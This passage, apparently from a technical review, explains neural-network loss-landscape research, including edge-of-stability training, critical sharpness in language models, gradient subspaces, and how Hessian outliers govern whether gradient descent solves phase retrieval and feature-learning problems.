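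The last two stages can be worked out exactly in the two-weight network. With error r = ab − 1, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so the change comes from the finite step size, and it is large only when the error is large. At a minimum, the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so shrinking the difference gives a flatter minimum.

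With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. Training that starts at (5, 0.21) has an initial loss of 0.00125 and a sharpness of about 25. The error changes sign and grows by about half at each step, until the loss peaks at 8.4 after 12 steps. By then a² − b² has shrunk enough for the oscillation to die out, and training settles at a minimum with a sharpness of about 12.8. A full network would then sharpen again, but the two-weight network stays at this minimum because its loss is zero all along the valley floor, so there is no gradient towards sharper minima.

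Damian and colleagues find that, over many cycles, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one eigenvalue reaches this limit, although in practice several often do.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle any number of eigenvalues at the limit by giving up on following individual jumps. They model the average position of the weights over many steps. The jumps along u cancel in this average, but the push towards lower sharpness does not. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the result is

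dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and it is 2α/β, the square of the displacement at which the two forces balance in the earlier equations. With this value, the flow is gradient flow minus the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. For several eigenvalues, a matrix of variances replaces σ².

In one run, a vision transformer was trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. One Hessian eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout and predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away from them.

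The loss along the central flow always falls, even when the measured loss rises. The measured loss is higher on average by σ²/η because the weights bounce between the valley walls. Reducing the step size removes most of this difference by letting the weights settle towards the valley floor. The central flow also separates two effects of a larger η, which moves the weights faster but confines them to flatter regions. The corresponding flow for RMSProp (Adam without momentum) shows that the optimiser adapts its steps to the local curvature and moves towards regions where it can take longer ones.

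The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the theory is its numerical accuracy, which falls at large step sizes and is often worse with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The theory covers only training that uses the full dataset at every step, which is rare in practice.

### Sharpness in language models

Mini-batches complicate the step-size limit because each batch has its own Hessian. Suppose the curvature along some direction is 0 on half the batches and 2 on the other half. The average curvature is 1, so full-batch training is stable for step sizes η up to 2. With random batches, the squared displacement stays the same on half the steps and is multiplied by (1 − 2η)² on the other half, so its average grows as soon as η exceeds 1. In noisy training, we therefore cannot tell from the sharpness alone whether a run is at the edge of stability.

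Cai and colleagues instead define training as being at the edge of stability when its step size is close to a critical step size. To find the critical step size, they build a quadratic model of the loss at a checkpoint, keep only the directions of positive curvature, and take the largest step size for which the average squared displacement stays bounded. For full-batch gradient descent, this recovers the limit of 2 divided by the sharpness.

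The positive directions of a large model cannot be separated out, so in practice the critical step size is estimated with the penalised simulations described in the discussion of the edge of convexity. The simulations use the same sequence of batches at every step size, and the estimate is the smallest step size at which the weights move beyond a set distance. In a typical case, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size and diverged at 1.2 times. Because the simulations are short, they can miss a slow divergence and somewhat overestimate the critical step size.

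Across their language-model runs, the critical step size was close to the real one at most checkpoints taken before the step size decayed. There were three kinds of exception:

- **Small batches.** With a 43-million-weight model on web text, runs with batches of 512 and 1,024 spent much of training at the edge, and a run with 256 spent less. At still smaller sizes, the simulations after the early phase were stable at every step size tested. Cai and colleagues also changed the step size and two other settings along with the batch size, so the effect does not come from batch size alone.
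- **Step-size cuts.** After a moderate cut, training left the edge and sometimes returned as the critical step size fell. After a large cut it did not return.
- **Excessive step sizes.** At a peak step size of 0.04, the critical value averaged only about a tenth of the real one. Training continued, but the final loss was worse.

Across five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared was larger for datasets on which training could use large batches without a noticeable loss in final quality. With so few datasets, this correlation is only suggestive.

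Simulating training at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) propose a proxy for curvature that needs no second derivatives, which the fastest attention code often does not support. The proxy, called the *critical sharpness*, is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. Repeatedly doubling or halving the step size, then bisecting, finds this threshold in five or six evaluations of the loss.

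For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It therefore depends on the current parameters. In the loss with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, it is almost exactly 100 at (1, 1), about 50 at (0.0001, 1) and 0.01 at (0, 1). In full-batch training of small image classifiers, critical sharpness stayed nearly constant while the true sharpness climbed, then jumped to the limit. A nearly constant critical sharpness early in training is therefore weak evidence that the landscape is not sharpening.

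In small language models trained with AdamW, the proxy followed the sharpness of the preconditioned Hessian well. Kalra and colleagues then applied it to public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training, on 4 trillion tokens, and through a later stage on 50 billion more. The step size shrank over the same period, which raised the stability limit, so this rise would be expected at the edge of stability. It does not show that the model was at the edge, because Kalra and colleagues did not compare the two step sizes as Cai and colleagues did.

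Crossing the sharpness limit can also ruin an expensive training run. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) track the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian during training. The top eigenvector usually turns by less than 0.1 radians per step, so each estimate can start from the previous one and needs only about five Hessian-vector products. They trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights) at a peak step size of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly, but in the two deeper models the curvature surged while the step size was warming up, and training diverged.

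Their remedy is to keep half the layers switched off until the step-size warm-up ends, then switch them on in stages. In a test on web text with a deliberately high step size, a 16-layer model trained this way reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 25, while the best rival method reached 50 and the unmodified model diverged. At a conventional step size of 0.0004, a model with staged layers and no warm-up only matched the ordinary recipe, though its training was more stable.

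### Which eigenvalues carry the learning

If a few eigenvalues are so much larger than the rest, training might take place almost entirely along their eigenvectors. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence for this. They trained image classifiers, including an 18-layer residual network, by stochastic gradient descent. At intervals they computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set and measured

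‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

where g_top is the part of the gradient g that lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors, and k is the number of classes. The fraction started small and soon rose close to 1. The span itself changed little after about the first 100 steps, although the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept turning.

Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a small step along g_top should lower the loss almost as much as a step along g, since the first-order decrease is η times the squared length of the vector used for the step. They concluded that learning may happen mostly in the small subspace containing g_top, but they did not train a network using only g_top.

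Song and others (2024) trained networks by stochastic gradient descent until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top subspace, the span of the Hessian's top eigenvectors (at least 95% by length, averaged over recent steps). They then projected every later update, recomputing the eigenvectors each time. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in the top subspace, but training went as well as before when they kept only the small remainder. They tested a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on film-review sentences. The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy when the projection began, so the result is not limited to the end of training.

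The example with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 shows how both findings can be true. At x = 0.01, y = 10, the gradient is (1, 0.1), so 99% of its squared length lies along the steep direction. However, the steep direction accounts for only 0.005 of the loss, or about 1%, while the flat direction accounts for 0.5.

A single step could remove that 1%, but batch noise puts it back. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives, for a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, the step sizes at which each kind of projected update lowers the expected loss. For a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, displacement d and gradient noise of variance s², the condition works out as

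η < 2λd² / (λ²d² + s²)

At the point above with s = 1, the step-size limit is 0.01 for the steep direction and about 2 for the flat one. At a step size of 0.01, updates along the steep direction leave the loss unchanged, while updates along the flat one still reduce it.

Song and others tested the role of noise by switching from mini-batches to the full dataset during training. At a small step size, the gradient left the top subspace almost at once and returned when they switched back. At large step sizes, it stayed in the top subspace even without noise, because the oscillation at the edge of stability has the same effect. Projecting the gradient onto the top subspace stopped progress at large step sizes too. This agrees with the central flow, in which most of the gradient drives oscillations across the valley that cancel out. The gradient's turn towards the top eigenvectors at the edge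 of stability probably also explains why critical sharpness jumps when full-batch training reaches that point.

They also measured each optimiser's effective step size, which is how far it moved the weights per unit of gradient, in each subspace over the transformer's first 1,000 full-batch steps. The effective step size outside the top subspace was 0.01 for gradient descent, 0.08 with momentum and 2.7 for Adam. Adam's was 0.0004 inside the top subspace. Adam also trained faster, which fits the idea that good optimisers speed up progress along flat directions without causing instability along steep ones.

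These experiments show that, after the first steps, most of the gradient lies along the top eigenvectors, but these directions account for little of the learning. The experiments don't show which of the remaining eigenvectors matter. All but a handful of directions lie outside the top subspace, and in language models the eigenvalues below the outliers decline gradually over many orders of magnitude. Learning could still happen in a small subspace of another kind. Song and others cite work that trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing accuracy, but those dimensions came from the path of an earlier training run, not from the Hessian.

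## Does the number of negative eigenvalues measure difficulty?

The popular argument that high-dimensional losses are easy to descend rests on three premises:

1. Critical points with high loss have many negative eigenvalues.
2. Gradient descent meets typical critical points.
3. The more negative eigenvalues a critical point has, the more easily gradient descent leaves it.

The link between high loss and many negative eigenvalues holds in random landscapes and, in a weak form, in small networks, but it does not by itself make networks with many weights easy to train. Dauphin and colleagues, who brought the link to machine learning, argued nearly the opposite, that saddles with high loss are surrounded by plateaus, which slow training and can be mistaken for local minima. To tell whether these networks are easy to train, one has to know where gradient descent goes and which negative directions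 help it once it is there.

### Where gradient descent ends up

Bray and Dean counted every critical point once, whether or not any descent path leads to it. But the probability that gradient descent reaches a minimum depends on the minimum's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which descent leads there. Minima that are rare in the count can have basins that fill almost the whole space, leaving very little for the common ones.

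In the spherical spin glass, for example, nearly all critical points above the energy barrier described earlier are saddles with many negative eigenvalues, as the popular argument requires. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) summarises what physicists know about descent in this model. From a random start, descent approaches the highest and widest minima and stays there, although deeper minima exist. Reaching those would take a time exponentially long in the number of variables.

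As the energy falls, the Hessian spectrum shifts to the right and the remaining downhill directions become flatter. Gradient descent slows, then stalls at the energy barrier, where the left edge of the spectrum reaches zero. Physicists call the points where it stalls *marginal states*, because their smallest eigenvalue is about zero. Gradient descent therefore gets past all the high-index saddles but still stops above the lowest energy, by a margin that grows with the number of layers the model represents.

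Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested whether networks behave in the same way. They trained four networks on image datasets. The smallest was a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and the largest had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units and about 300 million weights. Another was an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million weights. They recorded the loss and the average squared distance that the weights moved between two moments of training. In the glass, this distance rises, pauses at a fixed value while the system is stuck in one minimum, and then rises again. The pause is longer in older systems.

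While the loss was falling, the networks also moved more slowly as they aged. Then the loss came close to zero and the ageing stopped. After correcting for the changing strength of the batch noise, the researchers found that the weights moved in the same way at all later times, as if they were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape. The distance curves never paused. (The residual network did not train for long enough to show the final stage clearly.)

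Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions rather than to barriers, partly because it also occurred in the network with a single hidden layer, a type that theory suggests has no barriers. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion using noisy gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They saw ageing at low noise, but none of the trapping or diverging relaxation times of a real glass.

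In the experiments, these networks mostly moved through flat regions of the loss. They did not stop at the high marginal states of the glass, and they were not seen moving from one typical saddle to the next, as the popular argument assumes.

### One useful direction among many

How easy it is to escape a critical point depends on where the negative directions lead, as well as how many there are. Phase retrieval is a good test case because its solution is known in advance. The task is to recover a vector w* of N unknown numbers from M measurements. Each measurement gives the size, but not the sign, of yᵢ = xᵢ·w*, where xᵢ is a known random vector. When the number of measurements per unknown, α = M/N, is below 0.5, no method does better than guessing.

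Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, studied gradient descent on the loss

L = ½ Σ (yᵢ² − ŷᵢ²)² / (1 + yᵢ²)

where ŷᵢ = xᵢ·w is the prediction of a candidate w that stays on a sphere. The *overlap* between w and w* is 1 or −1 at a solution, since −w* fits the measurements equally well. At a random start it is only about 1/√N.

Measurement i adds the matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ to the Hessian, with the weight

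fᵢ = (6ŷᵢ² − 2yᵢ²) / (1 + yᵢ²)

At a random start, about a third of these weights are negative. They belong to measurements whose true value is large and whose predicted value is small. A large true value means that xᵢ has a large component along w*, so the negative weights make the loss curve downward in that direction. After accounting for the sphere, the curvature averaged over the data is −2.49α along w* and zero in all other directions.

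Random variation in any particular set of measurements spreads the other eigenvalues on both sides of zero. A large share of them are therefore negative at every α, but moving along almost all of the corresponding directions only fits that random variation.

The useful direction, w*, stands out only if there is enough data. The curvature along w* grows in proportion to α, while the random scatter in curvature grows more slowly. If α is small, some directions curve downward more steeply than w* by chance, and w* is a mixture of many eigenvectors, none of which points noticeably towards the solution. If α is large enough, one eigenvalue separates from the bottom of the bulk, and the overlap between its eigenvector and w* does not shrink as N grows.

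This change is the *Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition*. It also occurs in the spiked random matrix described earlier, where an eigenvalue leaves the semicircle once the spike is strong enough. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, prove that the transition occurs for a broad family of matrices built from data, including the Hessians of quadratic losses whose coefficients depend on the labels. The extreme eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk below the threshold, while above it an outlier appears and carries information about the hidden directions.

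Bonnaire and colleagues found two thresholds for phase retrieval, one for the random start and one for the marginal states where descent gets stuck. In the limit of very large N:

| Measurements per unknown | Hessian at a random start | Marginal states | Result of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| α below 1.13 | No eigenvector points towards the solution | Minima | Gets stuck |
| α from 1.13 to 6.55 | One negative outlier points towards the solution | Minima | Loses the direction and gets stuck |
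| α above 6.55 | One negative outlier points towards the solution | Saddles with exactly one negative eigenvalue, pointing towards the solution | Finds the solution |

Counting negative eigenvalues gives the wrong prediction here. At α = 1, descent fails even though a random start has a large share of negative eigenvalues. At α = 7, descent succeeds even though it passes through a state with only one negative eigenvalue out of N.

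In the middle row of the table, descent starts with a useful direction but does not benefit from it. As descent proceeds, the predictions begin to fit the measurements. This changes the weights fᵢ, and after a finite time the outlier moves back into the bulk. At α of about 5.05, for example, this takes about 3 units of time. Until then the overlap grows roughly as e^(ct)/√N, where c depends on the curvature, so it needs a time proportional to log N to become noticeable. If N is large enough, the outlier always disappears before that happens.

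Real problems have finite N, and log N grows very slowly. The factor √N is about 45 for 2,048 unknowns and 1,000 for a million, and the corresponding times are 3.8/c and 6.9/c. A problem nearly 500 times larger needs less than twice as long, so descent can often build up an overlap before the direction vanishes. In one run with N = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the overlap already had a magnitude of about 0.4 when the loss reached a plateau. The plateau still had a descent direction, and the run ended at the solution.

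To check this account, Bonnaire and colleagues removed the early advantage by keeping the overlap at zero for 60,000 steps before letting ordinary gradient descent continue. Runs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 unknowns then began to succeed at about the same α, roughly 5.5, whereas runs from a random start had succeeded at much lower values. The theory predicts 6.55, and an alternative calculation from statistical physics gives 6.9, so the exact value for the marginal states remains uncertain.

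### How much data a starting point requires

The useful direction can be even harder to find if the loss does not curve downward along it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classify problems with one hidden direction by the shape of the average loss near a random start. They define the *information exponent*, k, as the order of the first non-zero derivative of this loss with respect to the overlap m with the hidden direction, taken at m = 0. If k = 1, the loss slopes towards the solution at that point. If k = 2, it has no slope but curves downward, as in phase retrieval. If k is 3 or more, it has neither slope nor curvature there.

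They study stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. A rough calculation recovers their results. With step size η, each step moves the weights by η/N times the gradient, and the pull towards the solution adds about (η/N)m^(k−1) to the overlap. Each step also adds random movement in all the other directions, which dilutes the overlap by a fraction of about η²/(2N). For the pull to win, η can be at most about m^(k−2). At the start m is about 1/√N, so for k of 3 or more the overlap needs about

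N / (η m^(k−2)) ≈ N^(k−1)

steps to grow, and each step uses up one example. When k = 2 the overlap grows by a constant factor every N steps or so, which brings in a logarithm.

| Towards the solution, the average loss has | Examples needed, to leading order | With N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A slope (k = 1) | N | 1,000 |
| Negative curvature but no slope (k = 2) | Between N log N and N (log N)² | 6,900 to 48,000 |
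| Only a third-order term (k = 3) | N², up to logarithms | 1 million |
| Only a fourth-order term (k = 4) | N³, up to logarithms | 1 billion |

The theorems determine how the numbers grow with N, and the last column sets all constants to 1. Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that when k is 2 or more, almost all the examples are used to find the first noticeable overlap. The rest of the descent needs only a number of examples proportional to N.

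They remark that in many of these problems the Hessian at the start has many positive and many negative eigenvalues, but the classification does not use them. A problem with k = 3 can have hundreds of negative eigenvalues at its starting point and still need a thousand times as many examples as a problem with a slope there. The rates apply only to methods that use each example once. Later work showed that networks that reuse examples can learn many such targets with a number of examples proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

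### Outliers and feature learning

Phase retrieval has a single hidden vector. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer and labels that depend on a few hidden directions in the input. Montanari and Wang use *feature learning* to mean finding those directions.

Montanari and Wang divide the directions that the label depends on into easy and hard ones. Suppose the label is a function of two hidden coordinates z₁ and z₂ and is unchanged when they are swapped. The sum z₁ + z₂ is then typically easy, and gradient descent learns it within a fixed number of steps, however large the input dimension. The difference z₁ − z₂ is hard. They prove that after any fixed number of steps the weights are still almost perpendicular to the hard directions.

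Training then depends on the Hessian at the point it has reached. The Hessian has a negative outlier whose eigenvector points partly along a hard direction if the number of examples per input dimension is above a threshold, but not if it is below. Montanari and Wang prove this for a single hidden neuron and for very wide networks. Their proof covers the Hessian on the network's training data, which is difficult because the weights depend on that data.

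For a single neuron with the smooth GELU activation learning phase retrieval, the threshold is about 4.35 examples per dimension at the random start. It rises to 5.85 after ten steps and levels off near 6.0. With another activation function it rises from 2.0 to 3.6. As in the work of Bonnaire and colleagues, descent moves the weights to places where the useful direction is harder to detect. (The similarity between 6.0 and their 6.55 means little, since the losses and models differ.)

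In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one close to the predicted value for both activations. The best known algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. Gradient descent needs about twelve times as many because the Hessian it follows weights the examples according to the loss and the activation, and this weighting is far from optimal.

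The threshold also accounts for a form of *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data but generalises only much later. With 5,000 dimensions and 5 examples per dimension, the GELU neuron never learned the hidden direction. With 10 examples per dimension it learned after about 300 steps, with 15 after about 100, and with 50 so soon that training and test loss barely diverged. Just above the threshold, the outlier eigenvalue has barely left the bulk, so growth along its eigenvector is slow.

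Montanari and Wang proved when the outlier appears, but not that gradient descent then follows it. Their theorems do not cover that step, which happens over times proportional to the logarithm of the dimension, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. They also note that the marginal-state method of Bonnaire and colleagues is qualitatively correct but not exact in general.

### What extra width contributes

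Larger networks are often easier to train, as the popular argument says. In the student network discussed earlier, adding neurons turned spurious minima into saddles. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) reports a similar benefit in a version of phase retrieval with more than one neuron. A teacher network averages the squared inputs of its p* neurons, and a student with p neurons is trained to match it. The loss has the same form as before, with a constant a in place of the 1 in the denominator.

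At a random start, wider students generally develop the informative outlier with less data. For a one-neuron teacher and a = 1, the threshold falls from 1.13 measurements per unknown for one student neuron to 1.0 for infinitely many. For very wide students, the threshold is p*(a + 1)/2. As a approaches zero, this becomes p*/2, so the Hessian at a random point can detect the teacher with as little data as the best possible method.

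At certain values of a, however, adding a neuron slightly raises the threshold. This happens near the width at which the transition changes type. In narrow students, the outlier's overlap with the teacher grows smoothly from zero as the amount of data increases. In wide students, it jumps to a finite value because the bulk ends in a very thin tail instead of a sharp edge.

The thin tail also makes finite-size problems easier. A matrix with a few thousand rows has too few eigenvalues to fill the tail, so its smallest bulk eigenvalue lies well inside the theoretical edge and the outlier becomes visible earlier. This gap shrinks slowly, as 1/log N. Annesi and colleagues estimated the smallest amount of data that could suffice at finite size and found that it fell steadily with width, so the exceptions probably disappear in practice.

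The extra neurons help by acting roughly like an average over many random starting points, which cancels some of the chance scatter around the useful direction. A larger proportion of useful negative eigenvalues does not explain the improvement, because a student with p neurons has pN weights and at most p × p* informative outliers, so the proportion is at most p*/N at every width. The analysis covers only the random start, and Annesi and colleagues leave open how width affects the marginal states where descent can get stuck.

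A network's size relative to its task also seems to matter more than its size alone, since increasing the number of inputs and neurons in the student network together turned a saddle into a minimum.

### Bad minima that trap descent and bad minima that do not

Spurious minima can be numerous and still harmless. If a loss has a billion of them and each has a basin filling 10⁻¹⁵ of the region where training starts, a random start has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one. In high dimensions, volumes differ by exponential factors, so far greater imbalances are normal.

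Bonnaire and colleagues describe earlier work on two problems, phase retrieval and the recovery of a hidden vector from a noisy matrix and tensor. Both have exponentially many bad minima, but gradient descent avoids them with near certainty. Almost every random start lies in the basins of the marginal states, and once those states gain a downhill direction towards the solution, descent continues past them. The deeper bad minima have basins so small that random starts almost never land in them. The success of gradient descent on a loss therefore does not show that the loss has no bad minima.

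Bad minima matter when their basins are large. In phase retrieval with very large N and α between 1.13 and 6.55, almost every random start ends in a marginal minimum whose overlap with the solution is zero. The final weights predict new measurements no better than random weights, although a perfect solution exists. The student network with one reversed neuron is a milder case because its loss is small, though a substantial share of runs end there.

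Baity-Jesi and colleagues found what may be another case by shrinking their network with one hidden layer from 10,000 hidden units to 10 and training it on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off above zero, and the distance the weights had moved now stopped growing for a time, as in a glass. They suggest that small networks get caught in bad minima and that a sharp transition separates such networks from large ones. The pause in the weights' movement is stronger evidence of bad minima than the high loss, because a network with 10 hidden units may be unable to fit the 50,000 training images even at its best minimum.

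The starting point can also affect whether gradient descent gets trapped in a bad minimum. Bonnaire and colleagues repeated phase retrieval on the same loss, but started each run along the eigenvector of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue at a random point. Gradient descent then recovered the solution with as little data as about α = 2.14, less than a third of the amount at which the marginal minima become saddles.
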